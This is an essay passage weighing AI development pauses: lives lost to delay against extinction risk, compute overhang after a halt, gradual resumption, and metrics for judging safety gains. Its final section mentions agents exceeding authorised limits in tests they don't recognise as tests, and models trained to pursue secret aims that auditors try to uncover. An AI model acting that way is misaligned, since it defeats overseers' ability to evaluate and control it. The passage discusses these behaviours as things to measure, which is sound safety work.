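About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, unrealistically, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. By this rough calculation, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would save a more realistic one million lives a year, the delay would need to reduce that chance by only about 0.013 points.

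This counts only deaths among people now living and leaves out poverty, illness and lost income. It also assumes that the delay reduces the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, or who thinks a delay would mainly help a more reckless developer, should reach the opposite conclusion. But most of the benefits don't depend on the newest model. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and a new drug would still need years of trials.

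### The jump after a pause

A common objection is that chip factories keep running and researchers keep having ideas during a pause, so developers can train a far more powerful model as soon as the pause ends. Researchers call this stored potential an overhang. Suppose the compute available for training grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year. After a two-year halt, the first new model could use 4² × 3² = 144 times as much effective compute as the last one. Developers would soon be about where they would have been without the pause, having skipped the intermediate models that would have given people some warning.

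The objection is serious for a long halt that ends suddenly, but much weaker for the delays companies have actually made. At the same rate, available compute grows by about 17% in six weeks.

Even for a long halt, the figure of 144 is probably too high. Companies buy chips partly to train better models, so they would order fewer, though demand for existing models would keep some factories busy. Researchers and investors would move to other fields. The researchers who stayed would find it harder to improve their methods if, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, many gains appear only at large scale. Governments could also cap chip production, as MIRI's treaty would allow.

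It is better to end the halt gradually. After a two-year halt, the largest permitted training run might double every three months, with tests at each step. If compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, developers would return to their old path two years later, after eight doublings. Regulators would face heavy pressure to go faster, especially if they suspected that another country was skipping steps. Pacing creates less of an overhang because capabilities never stop growing, but a strict speed limit could still create one if companies kept buying chips at the old rate.

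### Whether the time becomes safety

A company could spend a delay improving its products and come out of it no safer. Some measurements would help outsiders find out:

- How often agents exceed their authorised limits in tests they don't recognise as tests. The rate should fall from one generation to the next on tasks of the same difficulty, and it should not climb again on longer tasks.
- How quickly researchers find a hidden flaw. One team could deliberately train a model to pursue a secret aim, and another could try to discover it without being told what to look for.
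- Whether hired attackers can still steal the weights.
- How many of the staff and chips that a company moved to safety work are still there six months after training resumes.
- How far everyone else has got, for instance how many DNA suppliers screen their orders and how long hospitals take to fix a known software flaw.

Companies should publish their targets for these measurements before a delay begins, because it is easy to call any result progress afterwards. Comparing the results with gains in capability matters most. The time researchers need to find a planted flaw might halve during a year's delay, then double with the first model trained after it. The delay would have postponed that model by a year, but researchers would understand it no better than they had understood the old one when the delay began.
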